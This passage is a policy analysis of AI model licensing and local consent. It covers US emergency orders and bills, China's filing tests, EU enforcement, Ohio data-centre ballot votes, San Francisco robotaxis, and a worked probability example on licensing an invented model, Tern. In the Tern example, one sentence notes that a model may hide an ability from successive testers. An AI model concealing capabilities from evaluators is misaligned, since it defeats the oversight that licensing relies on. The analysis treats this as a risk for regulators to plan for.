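A developer can normally challenge a US agency's order in court, unless Congress provides otherwise. For an emergency order, the timing of the review matters as much as the right to it, because eighteen days is long enough for a company to lose customers to a rival but very short for a lawsuit. The Center for American Progress therefore wants mandatory disclosure and access to the courts whenever the government restricts a model, whatever law it uses, and suggests letting Congress override the restriction. Applying these rules to export controls would close the gap in court review that Anthropic faced, which a new AI statute might otherwise leave open. An emergency order should also expire after a few weeks unless a judge extends it, so that the government has to produce its evidence while the case still matters.

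As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would give states a modest role, letting their attorneys general choose to receive developers' reports of safety incidents. In November, Politico reported that Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the new version would require companies to disclose and audit their use of AI to build better AI, and would preempt only less strict state laws. States could then add protections, but developers might have to satisfy several sets of rules.

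None of these bills is likely to pass in its current form. Any that have not become law will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Democrats will then control both houses, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. To override a Trump veto, they would need about 30 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate.

### China's filing system

China has the clearest example of prior approval, although its law calls the process a filing. National rules in force since August 2023 cover generative AI services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes most public chatbots. Companies must assess the security of these services and file them with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator.

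The company first tests its training data and its model's answers against a national standard. It prepares at least 2,000 test questions on 31 kinds of risk, including inciting people to subvert the state, discrimination and breaches of commercial secrets. At least 90 per cent of the answers in a sample must be acceptable. The company must also show that the model refuses nearly all the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5 per cent of a set of ordinary questions. The 5 per cent limit prevents a company from passing with a chatbot that refuses every question.

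The company then applies to the regulator's provincial office, which examines the documents and tests the service. If satisfied, that office passes the application to the national office for further review. The service can open to the public once the filing is complete. The process can take months, and a company that hears nothing has to wait, which has much the same effect as a refusal.

The regulator had accepted 302 services by the end of 2024 and more than 700 a year later. A business that builds its product on a model that has already passed can usually register with the provincial office alone, which is much simpler. Provincial offices do much of the work, but as branches of a national system. A filing accepted in Shanghai is valid throughout the country, so Sichuan has no separate right to block the service.

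The large number of approvals shows that a government can review AI services before release without stopping the industry. It is weaker evidence that the review would prevent a catastrophe, because most of the tests concern what a chatbot says. The rules also cover only services offered to the public in mainland China, so a company can train a dangerous model and use it internally without this filing. A US authority could copy the split between full review and simple registration, but a test of loyalty to the state would clearly violate the First Amendment.

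### The European Union's power to intervene

The EU's AI Act does not require approval to release a general-purpose model. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the compute threshold for systemic risk, or of learning that it will, but does not have to wait for an answer. The developer must then assess and reduce the model's serious risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

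Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents and test a model itself or through independent experts, with access to the source code if necessary. A panel of scientists can alert it to a dangerous model. If the Commission finds serious grounds for concern, it can ask the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. A developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

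National governments can't license these models separately under the Act, because the Commission alone enforces the rules on general-purpose models. A developer can challenge the Commission's decisions in the EU's courts, which can cancel or change a fine.

Under a voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act, developers themselves decide before release whether a model's risks are acceptable. They report their reasoning to the Commission's AI Office. The Commission can disagree later, but by then Europeans may have used the model for months, or downloaded its weights, and a withdrawal order cannot retrieve those copies.

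### India's two weeks of permission

India's government briefly asked for prior permission in 2024. On 1 March the IT ministry issued an advisory telling online platforms to get its explicit approval before offering Indian users AI models that were unreliable or still being tested. The advisory followed a dispute over how Google's Gemini had answered a question about Prime Minister Narendra Modi. It set no test for models to pass and no deadline for a decision.

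Start-ups objected, and a junior minister said the rule was meant for large platforms. Lawyers doubted that the ministry could create a licence by advisory. An Indian start-up preparing an application would have had little idea what to include. On 15 March the ministry issued a replacement that dropped the permission requirement and asked companies to label unreliable models instead. The episode shows how quickly a government can announce a licence without deciding what it is for, but it gives no evidence about how a proper licence would work.

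### No public-interest finding

None of these governments has to find that a model would be good for society on balance before a company releases it. China's regulator mainly asks whether a service is secure and its answers are acceptable. The Commission asks whether a developer has met its duties and controlled systemic risks. The US export controls were about the risk of the models' capabilities reaching the wrong people, and the FRONTIER Act's emergency power would depend on catastrophic risk. These are all closer to safety findings than to public-interest findings, although China's version of safety includes political control.

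*The Great American AI Act Discussion Draft*, from the Office of Rep. Trahan, comes closest to a wider test. The FRONTIER Act grew out of this draft, which includes a definition that mentions the size of a model's "anticipated benefits and catastrophic risks". That wording would encourage someone to compare the two, but it does not require an authority to find that the benefits are greater before it allows a model's release.

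Officials may weigh benefits anyway. When Lutnick announced that Fable 5 could return, he said the approval would strengthen American leadership in AI. That benefit might justify accepting a small risk, but officials could also use it as an excuse to ignore a large one, and the government did not have to explain how much weight it gave the benefit. If a statute made such benefits a formal part of the decision, officials would at least have to state them, and a court could review whether the evidence supported them.

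The proposed bans also involve a judgement about the public interest, but Congress would make it once for a whole class of models. Supporters of a ban on superintelligence have decided that no likely benefit justifies the danger. A developer with an unusually safe design could make its case only to Congress.

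## Local consent for AI: data centres, robotaxis and state law

No American town can vote on whether a company may release an AI model, but many can stop the company from building a data centre nearby. Towns used that power heavily in 2026, and a Senate bill would give it to every affected community. Robotaxis operate on city streets, but California gives its cities almost no power to refuse them.

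### What a town can refuse

A data centre needs suitably zoned land. If the site is zoned for farms or houses, the developer needs the local council to rezone it, and the council can decline. A city that runs its own water utility may be able to refuse to supply water, especially to a site outside its boundaries. It can also withhold tax relief, which may make a project unprofitable without forbidding it.

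Towns usually have less say over electricity, because the state utility commission generally sets the terms on which a large customer can connect. Idaho, for instance, requires large new customers to have a contract that passes a "no harm" test, as Glosser explains. A town can refuse power only if it owns the utility.

Project Blue, a $3.6 billion data centre complex planned near Tucson, Arizona, needed several of these approvals. In June 2025 Pima County's supervisors voted 3 to 2 to rezone 290 acres of county land and sell it to the developer, Beale Infrastructure. The plan relied on Tucson's water, so the city would have had to annex the site. On 6 August the city council voted 7 to 0 against the project. Beale responded by switching to a cooling system that uses far less water and continued with the project. In December the state utility commission approved its electricity contract.

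A refusal of land is harder to design around. In February 2026 Wilmington, Ohio, rezoned four parcels totalling more than 500 acres, next to a proposed data centre campus, from rural residential to light industrial. Opponents took the decision to referendums, and on 3 November at least 79 per cent of voters voted to reverse each rezoning, according to WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026).

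In Upper Sandusky, also in Ohio, Smartland Energy had proposed a nearly $1 billion project to build a 150-megawatt gas plant on 46 acres and sell the power directly to a data centre on 100 acres next door. Nearly 77 per cent of voters chose to ban data centres from the city, which removed the plant's intended customer. WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities* (2026) reports that Smartland said it would take time to evaluate the outcome.

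A local refusal has to come early because many states protect a developer's vested rights. In those states, a new local rule can't undo an approval the developer already holds. WVXU expects Ohio projects that have permits or are under construction to go ahead largely as planned.

### The November votes

Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development* for the election encyclopedia Ballotpedia, counted 41 local measures on data centres in the 3 November elections. Voters took the more restrictive side in 40, approving 27 measures against data centres and defeating 13 in favour of them. Crowell & Moring's summary, that voters passed more than 40 measures to restrict data centres, is therefore slightly wrong.

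| What voters decided | Measures | States |
|---|---|---|
| Banned all data centres | 5 | California, Florida, Ohio |
| Banned most or only large ones | 12 | Kansas, Maine, Ohio |
| Paused development for six months | 3 | Maine |
| Required a public vote on certain projects | 2 | Ohio, Wisconsin |
| Added zoning rules | 2 | Ohio |
| Required financial guarantees for tax relief | 1 | Ohio |
| Refused a rezoning, a permitted use or a set of negotiating terms | 6 | Nevada, Ohio |
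| Gave advice against data centres | 9 | Illinois, New Jersey, Ohio |
| Rejected a new review requirement | 1 | North Dakota |

Overall, 77 per cent of voters opposed data centre development, according to Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026). In Perry, Ohio, 87 per cent voted to make developers post a bond to back their promises of jobs and tax revenue before they get tax incentives. Two other Ohio measures passed more narrowly. Grove City's requirement for a citywide vote on large developments won 54.6 per cent, and a zoning measure in Sprigg won 53 per cent.

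Most of the Ohio bans apply above 25 megawatts. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) explains that this threshold roughly separates what the public considers a normal data centre from a giant campus, although critics doubt it has a technical basis. One Kansas measure is based on water use instead. It bans for ten years any data centre that uses more than 100,000 gallons a day, and only another public vote can reverse it, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026).

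Some voters also removed the officials responsible. Voters in Piqua recalled three city commissioners, including the mayor and vice mayor, who had approved a Meta data centre a year earlier, and voters in Urbana recalled their mayor. These recalls will probably make councils elsewhere more wary of approving data centres, even where they have the legal power to do so.

These were not typical American towns, since citizens had started more than half of the measures and were unlikely to do so where nobody objected. But an August poll found that 75 per cent of Americans would oppose a data centre near their home, so the results may be close to opinion elsewhere.

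### State pauses and cancelled projects

New York imposed the first statewide moratorium on data centres on 14 July 2026, according to CBS News' *New York enacts country's first statewide moratorium on data centers*. For one year, Governor Kathy Hochul's order stops new environmental permits for data centres that can use 50 megawatts or more. The order also requires a state agency to draft terms that communities can use to negotiate with developers for benefits, according to Reason's *New York Becomes the First State To Ban New Data Centers* (2026), which criticises the order. Maine's legislature passed a moratorium in April, but the governor vetoed it.

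The pause in Texas could matter more, because the state is due to host a quarter of the country's planned AI construction, according to *Texas hits brakes on data centers* (Bickerton, 2026). Governor Greg Abbott began pausing new grid approvals and state permits in August. He lost the November election to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised a moratorium until the legislature passed new protections.

Thomas (2026), in *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America’s Planned Data Centers*, counts nine states whose governor or governor-elect has imposed or promised a pause. These states have 158.6 gigawatts of planned data-centre capacity in total. Thomas, whose company sells data on these projects, stresses that the governors promised pauses and new rules, not permanent bans, and that projects already under construction are less at risk.

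Estimates of how much local opposition has stopped vary by source. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) found that opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, between January and March. The same group counted 45 projects worth $68 billion in the next three months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Local opposition blocked 45 data center projects worth $68 billion* (2026). Adding the two totals could count a delayed project twice.

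Heatmap Pro, a data service, counts only data centre cancellations that followed sustained local opposition. Its total for the first nine months of 2026 was at least $260 billion, about half of it from July to September (Random Lengths News, *Data Center Cancellations Surpass $260 Billion in 2026*, 2026). *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) estimates that $64 billion of investment was halted in that quarter, roughly half of Heatmap's figure for the same months.

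Heatmap has the best available count of cancellations because it excludes projects that are only delayed. Heatmap considers it an undercount, since only about 60 per cent of projects disclose their planned investment. But companies also announce far more data centres than they build, so opponents may get credit for stopping some that would have failed anyway.

### A moratorium with two conditions

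In March 2026 U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (S. 4214). It would stop all construction and upgrading of AI data centres, including work already under way, which most local measures allow to continue. It covers any site used to develop or run AI models "at scale", and other sites above 20 megawatts that have the dense power supply or liquid cooling typical of AI.

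The moratorium would last until Congress passed laws that met a list of conditions and expressly ended it. The laws would have to require the federal government to review and approve AI products before release. They would also have to ensure that affected communities are "empowered to approve or reject" each data centre built or upgraded after the moratorium. Other conditions cover household electricity bills, the environment, subsidies, union jobs and sharing the gains from AI with workers.

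Under the terms of S. 4214, the moratorium would end only once Congress had both created a licensing system for AI products and given communities their veto. Until then, even a town that wanted a data centre couldn't have one. AI companies can now keep building if Congress does nothing, but under the bill inaction would stop them from expanding, so they would have a strong reason to support some kind of federal approval.

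They would also have a reason to support a weak kind. The bill requires approved products to be safe and effective and not to threaten "the future of humanity", among other things, but does not specify what evidence would show this. An agency under pressure to restart construction might therefore approve almost anything. Congress could also drop either condition by repealing the moratorium with an ordinary law.

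Once the moratorium ended, the two approvals would operate separately. Suppose a company wants to build a 200-megawatt data centre in a small town and release a new model. If the federal agency approves the model but the town rejects the building, the company can release the model from data centres it already has. If the town approves the building but the agency refuses the model, the company can still build and run other models there. It could probably also use the refused model internally, because the bill requires approval only before release.

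This division between local and wider risks is sensible, but the bill does not define important terms. An "affected" community could be the town that hosts the building, a village downstream, or everyone who shares its electricity supplier. If they all had a veto, few data centres would get built. "Upgrading" could mean adding a new hall or replacing old chips. If it includes replacing chips, a town could make an existing data centre obsolete by refusing every replacement, which is a far greater power than refusing a new data centre.

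### A model can be trained somewhere else

A company can train a model in Texas, copy its weights to Virginia and, within hours, serve customers in Upper Sandusky, whatever voters there decide about data centres. Higgins's *In New York, a data center moratorium sparks questions* quotes Sid Jha, who runs a climate-risk company, as saying that data centres "will just move to the states with more favorable regulations". Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, warned that they might move overseas.

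A company could also train a very capable model without exceeding the 25-megawatt limit in many Ohio towns. If each Nvidia H100 chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling and networking, a site at the limit could hold almost 18,000 of them. At 40 per cent of their top speed, they would perform 10^26 operations in under six months, enough to reach New York's threshold for a frontier model. Newer chips would take less time. The limit still makes sense for protecting a town's electricity supply.

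The best reply is that computing power is scarce. Frontier developers need enormous campuses, and a limited number of places have enough land, power and water for them. A company refused by one county may build in the next, but hundreds of refusals could leave it with nowhere to build quickly or cheaply. If nine states with 41 per cent of planned capacity paused at once, the industry would probably slow, even though no single state had meant to regulate AI models. S. 4214 would go further by banning exports of AI hardware to any country without comparable laws, which would make it harder for developers to move abroad.

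So far the refusals have done little to limit construction. Cleanview's *Data Center Construction Just Slowed for the First Time* (2026) used satellite images to track when buildings start to go up. Developers began 8.4 gigawatts of capacity between July and September, down 28 per cent from the previous quarter's record but up 55 per cent from a year earlier. October was the second-biggest month on record. The country now has 58 gigawatts under construction, nearly as much as the 65 already operating. The summer fall may also have had other causes, such as equipment delays. The pauses that governors promised in November came too late to affect these figures.

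Even if refusals eventually make computing scarce, they can't direct what remains towards safer uses. It will go to the companies that can pay most, which are likely to include the leading AI developers. A university that wants to test models for dangerous behaviour might be priced out first. National Law Review suggests that owners of existing data centres could charge higher rents because they will face fewer new competitors, much as hospitals were meant to benefit from certificate-of-need laws. A reasonable argument for a general slowdown is that it might give governments time to write better rules, but it would slow careful and careless developers alike.

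The opponents have mostly made demands that a developer could meet without making its models any safer. Voters in Ohio complained about electricity bills, noise, water and secrecy, and Hinojosa wants union labour and an end to non-disclosure agreements.

A large state could ask for more, because a developer can't easily replace a quarter of the country's planned capacity. Texas could, for example, require a data centre to protect model weights from theft before it gets a state permit. This condition would concern the building but also reduce a danger that extends well beyond Texas. A town of 6,000 people would struggle to write such a condition or check compliance.

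### Robotaxis on San Francisco's streets

A company can serve San Francisco with robotaxis only by operating them there, so a refusal by the city could keep the AI system away from the people at risk. But in California, the state makes that decision. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues permits to test and deploy driverless cars, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether they may carry passengers and charge fares.

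In 2023 Cruise, owned by General Motors, and Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, asked the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) for permission to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. The city objected. Its fire chief reported 55 incidents that year in which robotaxis interfered with her crews, for example by blocking a fire engine or driving into an emergency scene. Transport officials complained that stalled cars held up buses, and wanted the companies to expand in stages. The CPUC approved both applications on 10 August by 3 votes to 1.

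A week later a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and the company agreed to the DMV's request to halve its fleet. On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car struck her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise later admitted giving federal investigators a false report about the crash. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024, while Waymo kept its permits and expanded.

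The state took 22 days to suspend the permit, which suggests that a state can act fairly quickly when the company already needs its permit to operate. The case only partly vindicates San Francisco, which had warned mainly about cars blocking emergency crews and traffic, not about a car dragging someone it had hit. But the city was right that the companies were expanding before regulators understood how the cars behaved in unusual situations. It also had evidence the state lacked, because firefighters and bus drivers saw problems that never became reportable collisions.

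California cities can't license robotaxis or limit their number, although they license ordinary taxis. State law generally stops a city from making its own traffic rules unless the legislature allows it. A 2024 bill to give cities more control over driverless cars failed, but another that year gave local officials two narrower powers, which took effect in July 2026. Police can send a company a notice when one of its driverless cars breaks a traffic law, and emergency officials can tell a company to keep its cars out of an area. The company must pass that instruction on to its fleet within two minutes. The DMV still decides what happens to a company's permit.

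Cities also have some power as landowners. Waymo needed a permit from San Francisco's city-owned airport before it could operate there, much as the cloud researchers needed Alameda's permission to use its pier. A city can also enforce its noise rules, even though it can't object to how the cars drive. In December 2025 Santa Monica and Waymo sued each other over noise, including beeping, from two charging lots where the cars gathered at night.

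A legislature could give cities a better role without giving each one a veto. Vetoes would make a regional taxi service difficult, because a passenger might have to change cars at a city boundary. But a state that denies cities a veto should at least collect the evidence that only they have. San Francisco, for example, could have had the right to present its incident records to the CPUC, require an answer to each serious problem, and ask for an urgent review if the same problem recurred.

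### Who may regulate AI in a state

The dispute between California and its cities resembles a larger one between Congress and the states. Technology companies and the Trump administration want federal law to preempt many state laws on AI. They argue that 50 sets of rules would burden developers, especially small ones. They also argue that a large state such as California could in effect set the rules for everyone, because a company will not train a separate model for it.

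That argument is strongest for rules on how companies build models, since a bad rule would mostly harm people outside the state that made it, and much weaker for rules on which chatbots a state's own schools may use. Opponents of preemption also point out that Congress has not passed a comprehensive law to replace the state ones. Preemption before such a law could leave the largest developers with fewer duties than they have now under California's and New York's laws.

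Without preemption, a state has considerable freedom. In 2023 the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers had been kept in very small pens, even though nearly all the farms were in other states. By similar reasoning, a state might ban the sale of a model whose developer had skipped certain safety tests, wherever it was trained. The First Amendment could still limit what the tests covered.

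The main proposals would take away different parts of this freedom. In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to stop states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove that provision, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). That December President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to withhold some federal broadband money from states with AI laws it considered onerous. His order also created a team of government lawyers to challenge state AI laws in court. A president can't repeal a state law by order, so a state could keep its law if it was willing to risk the money and defend it against a lawsuit.

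The Great American AI Act, the draft that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan published in June 2026, would stop states for three years from regulating how companies develop AI, though states could still regulate how people use it. The ban would expire along with the main federal duties on developers unless Congress renewed them. This is fair, because states would not remain unable to regulate development after the federal rules had ended. Trahan's reworked FRONTIER Act would instead set a minimum that states could exceed, as Lau and colleagues report.

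| Proposal | Could a state refuse a data centre? | Could it restrict a use of AI? | Could it regulate how companies build models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-year moratorium (2025, defeated) | Probably | Mostly not | No |
| Executive order (December 2025) | Yes | Yes, at some risk to federal money | Yes, at some risk to federal money |
| Great American AI Act (June 2026 draft) | Probably | Yes | Not for three years |
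| FRONTIER Act (reworked version) | Probably | Probably | Yes, if its rules are stricter than the federal ones |

A state could probably still refuse data centres under all four, because it would be using ordinary law on land, water and electricity. The December order said the administration's proposed federal law should leave most state rules on data centres alone. States therefore seem likely to keep their power over the buildings, whatever happens to their power over the models. Officials worried about models may be tempted to refuse buildings instead, much as California used the cost of nuclear waste to justify a ban on reactors.

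The June draft would also be difficult to apply to laws that could count as rules about either use or development. Suppose Illinois forbids hospitals to use any model whose developer has not tested it for deception during training. Illinois would call this a rule about use, because it applies only to hospitals in Illinois, but the developer would call it a rule about development, because the only way to comply is to change the training. After the Supreme Court's uranium ruling, some judges might accept Illinois's description, because the law directly regulates only hospitals. Others might reason that a state could then recreate every banned rule by attaching it to a use. Congress could avoid years of litigation by stating whether a state may ban the use of a model because of how its developer built it.

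## A worked example: one frontier model through a licence, a public-interest finding and a veto

Suppose a developer asks a national authority for a licence to offer a new model, Tern, to the public from the developer's own servers. The authority must make a safety finding and then a public-interest finding, after which each of 50 states can refuse. Tern and all the figures in this table are invented. The figures are round to make the arithmetic easy to follow, and nobody knows the real ones for any frontier model.

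| Invented input | Value |
|---|---|
| Chance, before testing, that a model like Tern has an unacceptable hazard | 2% |
| Share of hazardous models that fail the test | 80% |
| Share of safe models that wrongly fail the test | 10% |
| Highest chance of hazard the statute accepts | 1% |
| Benefit if Tern is safe | $5 billion |
| Harm if Tern is hazardous | $400 billion |
| Chance that any one state refuses | 2% |

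The unacceptable hazard might be serious help for a novice who wants to grow a dangerous virus.

### What a test result proves

In 10,000 applications like Tern's, a 2 per cent rate would mean 200 hazardous models and 9,800 safe ones. The test would fail 160 of the hazardous models and pass the other 40. It would also fail 980 of the safe models and pass the other 8,820.

So 8,860 models pass, of which 40 are hazardous, and the chance of a hazard after a pass is about 0.45 per cent. Another 1,140 fail, of which 160 are hazardous, so the chance after a failure is about 14 per cent. The statute allows up to 1 per cent. Tern's chance before the test was 2 per cent, so it needs a pass.

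About six out of seven models that fail the test are safe, but a 14 per cent chance of a catastrophe is still a good reason to refuse a licence. However, if the government had to prove in court that a model was more likely than not to be hazardous, it would lose every case that rested on this test alone. A statute that puts the burden of proof on the government should therefore say that a failed test, or a specified chance of hazard, is enough for a refusal.

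The result depends heavily on the inputs. If the test caught only 40 per cent of hazardous models, the chance of a hazard after a pass would be 1.3 per cent, and Tern would not qualify. If instead 10 per cent of similar models were hazardous before testing, the chance after a pass would be 2.4 per cent. This starting figure is probably the hardest to defend, because there is no long record of similar models to count. Honest experts who agree about the test could therefore still disagree about whether to grant the licence.

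If Tern passed a second test that was just as accurate and made unrelated mistakes, the chance of a hazard would fall to 0.1 per cent. But two tests often share a weakness. A model that hides an ability from one group of testers may well hide it from the next. Letting the developer retake the test until the model passes is worse. A hazardous model has a one-in-five chance of passing each time, so if the results were independent, it would have a 49 per cent chance of passing at least once in three attempts. The authority should count every attempt, including any the developer made privately with the same test.

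### Whether the benefit is worth the remaining risk

A simple rule for the public-interest finding is to approve Tern if (1 − p)B exceeds pH. Here p is the chance of a hazard, B is the benefit if Tern is safe and H is the harm if it is not. B should include only the benefit Tern adds beyond what existing models provide. The two sides are equal when H is (1 − p)B ÷ p, which is called the break-even harm.

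| | Chance of hazard | Break-even harm | Decision if the harm is $400 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before testing | 2% | $245 billion | Refuse |
| After a pass | 0.45% | About $1,100 billion | Approve |
| After a failure | 14% | About $31 billion | Refuse |

The test can change the decision only if the harm is between about $31 billion and $1,100 billion. The authority would approve a model that failed the test if the harm were below that range, and refuse one that passed if the harm were above it. With a harm of $2,000 billion, for instance, Tern could meet the 1 per cent safety limit and still fail the public-interest finding.

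If a hazardous Tern would cause $400 billion of harm, the test is worth about $2.8 billion, because the authority would otherwise refuse Tern and the public would gain nothing. With the test, Tern has an 88.2 per cent chance of being safe and passing, which gives an expected benefit of $4.4 billion, and a 0.4 per cent chance of being hazardous and passing anyway, which gives an expected harm of $1.6 billion.

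The rule leaves out irreversibility, because it compares approving Tern now with never approving it. If the authority could withdraw Tern after a quarter of the harm had occurred, H would be only $100 billion, and the rule would favour approval without any test. If the developer published Tern's weights, nobody could withdraw the model and H would stay at $400 billion. The authority may also have a better option than approving or refusing, such as waiting a month for more evidence.

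It also leaves out who bears the harm. If half of the $400 billion fell on people in other countries, an authority that counted only harm at home would use $200 billion, which is below the $245 billion break-even point, and would approve Tern untested. Even if the authority counted everyone, the $5 billion might go mostly to the developer and its customers, while the harm fell on people who had never used the model. The total would be the same whether or not anyone compensated them.

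People may disagree about the value of H. If the $400 billion stands for 40,000 deaths at $10 million each, somebody has to choose the $10 million. At $3 million per death, the authority would approve Tern without a test, while at $30 million it would refuse Tern even if it passed. The rule also treats a 1-in-220 chance of losing $400 billion as no worse than a certain loss of $1.8 billion, and many people would pay more than that to avoid a disaster their society might not recover from. A legislature can settle these questions in advance by fixing a value per death or a limit on risk that applies however large the benefit.

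### What a delay costs

Suppose Tern would produce its $5 billion benefit at $100 million a week for 50 weeks, until better models made it obsolete. Each week of review then loses $100 million if Tern is safe and passes, or about $88 million on average. Since the test is worth $2.8 billion, the review is worthwhile if it takes less than about 32 weeks. A 22-month review, like the Kemmerer reactor's, would last longer than Tern's useful life.

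Real models also lose their lead quickly. Between February 2024 and June 2026, 17 models led the capability index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from more than 50 benchmarks, and they held first place for a median of about seven weeks. The longest lead since GPT-4's was 98 days, by OpenAI's o1. Epoch AI counted any higher score as a change of leader, and some leads would be moderately longer if it ignored differences within the margin of error. The pace was still fast in November 2026, when Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new flagship models within ten days, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026).

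The 30 days of government access in the June order would take up more than half of a typical lead. A 60-day review would outlast the lead, and a 22-month review would last as long as nearly 14 leads. New medicines can take years. An authority as slow as the reactor regulator would also be reviewing about 14 current or former leading models at once, along with all the models that never led.

But a review could sensibly take longer than seven weeks. A model remains useful after a rival passes it, and people might use Tern for most of a year. Losing first place hurts the developer much more than it hurts the public. If every developer had to wait equally long, their order wouldn't change, though foreign developers outside the system could move ahead. The seven-week figure is therefore a better guide to how hard developers will push for a quick decision than to how quickly the authority should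 decide.

The same figure means that the authority could learn little from its own record. If it passed one model like Tern every seven weeks, it would pass a hazardous one about once every 30 years on average. Five years without a disaster would hardly show whether the test caught 80 per cent of hazardous models or only 40 per cent.

### Letting a small group use it first

The authority could reduce the losses from waiting by letting a few people use Tern while it gathers evidence. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, an economics preprint by Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), studies when a regulator should do this.

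They assume that one developer has a finished AI system, which it can release in two periods. The system may harm its users and other people, and the harm to others grows in proportion to the number of users. Nobody knows how large the harm is. The developer is at least as optimistic as the regulator, who can't observe how optimistic it is. A release to a small group in the first period may produce information about the harm. Each additional user makes this more likely, but by less than the one before. The regulator can withdraw the system in the second period, which prevents further harm.

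The best policy then has two stages. If the expected harm is small compared with the benefit, the regulator allows a full release immediately. Otherwise it limits the number of users in the first period and uses what it learns to approve or withdraw the system in the second. The best number of test users, n, is

n = κ × (αΛN ÷ κ)^(1 ÷ (1 − α))

up to a maximum of κ. N is the whole population, κ is the number of users at which the test is certain to be informative, and α, which lies between 0 and 1, describes how the chance of learning grows with the size of the test. Λ compares the future gain per person from being able to release the system after good news with the expected loss from letting one more person use it now.

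With invented values of 100 million for N, 10 million for κ, 0.5 for α and 0.1 for Λ, the regulator would allow 2.5 million test users, which would give it a 50 per cent chance of learning something. A more optimistic developer, with a Λ of 0.16, would want 6.4 million.

A tax on the damage would work if the developer and the regulator agreed about the risk, because the developer would then expect to pay for all the harm it caused. An optimistic developer expects to pay less than the regulator expects it to, so it releases too widely. The regulator could instead tax the harm it expects, but to set the right tax it would need to know what the developer believes, and a developer could lower its tax by pretending to be pessimistic. A limit on the number of users avoids this problem, because every developer in the model wants a larger test than the regulator does and so goes up to the limit,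 whatever it believes. Guerreiro and colleagues find that the limit also works when a company can't pay for all the damage it causes, whereas any tax based on actual harm becomes less effective.

This is a strong argument for testing and approval over liability alone, but the result is "optimal" only by the regulator's estimate of the risk. If the regulator greatly overestimates that risk, the formula will give a test that is too small, and the calculation won't show the mistake. The model also leaves out the fixed cost of running a test, and the paper acknowledges that companies might capture the regulator and that harms might be hard to measure.

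Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) reached a weaker conclusion in an earlier version of the paper. In that version, the developer also chose how innovative to make its system, and testing followed by approval did not guarantee an efficient result because the developer might choose the wrong level of innovation. The 2026 version starts with a system that already exists, so its result can help the authority decide what to do with Tern, but not judge whether the developer should have built it.

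Suppose Tern passes its test and the authority lets 1 per cent of the expected users have it for four weeks. If such a trial exposed half of the hazardous models that pass the test, the chance of a hazard would fall from 0.45 to 0.23 per cent. The trial would avoid about $900 million of expected harm and cost everyone else about $400 million in delayed benefits. It is clearly worthwhile on these figures, since the trial itself would add at most $18 million of expected harm if harm is proportional to the number of users.

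Like any staged release, the trial is riskier if a single misuse could cause the whole disaster. It could then carry up to $1.8 billion of expected harm. The authority could admit only trusted organisations, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. OpenAI has done the same with GPT-6 Cyber, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. That makes the trial safer but less informative, because the way hospitals and security firms use the model won't show the authority what a criminal would try.

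If nobody can reverse a release, the model's second stage disappears, and the regulator should approve systems whose expected benefit is at least as large as their expected harm and forbid the rest. This is essentially the same rule as comparing (1 − p)B with pH. Publishing weights to a small group is close to this case, since any member can copy them. The authority would have to get its evidence from tests inside the developer's own systems.

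### Fifty states, each with a veto

Suppose Tern now has both findings, but any state can stop its release nationwide. If each of the 50 states independently has a 2 per cent chance of refusing, the chance that all consent is 0.98 to the power of 50, or about 36 per cent. Tern will probably not go on sale, even though each state is very likely to consent. For Tern to have a 90 per cent chance of going on sale, each state's chance of refusing would have to be about 0.2 per cent.

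States don't really decide independently. They read the same reports, and governors of the same party often act together. If all 50 always made the same decision, they would consent 98 per cent of the time. But a state that knows it can block the release alone may refuse more often, to be paid for its consent. The last state to agree could demand a large part of the $5 billion.

These vetoes would also not select safer models if states refused at random. They would block 64 per cent of the hazardous models that had passed the test and 64 per cent of the safe ones, so the chance that a released model was hazardous would still be 0.45 per cent. The vetoes would lower that chance only if states were more likely to refuse hazardous models than safe ones, which would require them to know something the national testers had missed.

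A territorial opt-out would let each state keep Tern off its own market without stopping sales elsewhere. On average, one state would opt out. A majority rule would stop the release everywhere, but only if at least 26 states objected.

| Rule | Chance that Tern goes on sale | Average benefit lost if Tern is safe | Effect on a hazard that spreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any state can veto | 36% | $3.2 billion | One refusal prevents domestic sales |
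| Each state can opt out | Almost 100% | $100 million | A refusing state is still exposed |
| At least 26 states must refuse | Almost 100% | Almost nothing | Only a majority can prevent sales |

The loss under the opt-out is calculated on the assumption that Tern's benefits are spread evenly among the states. An opt-out is the best of these rules for disputes about local use, because only the refusing state gives up the benefit.

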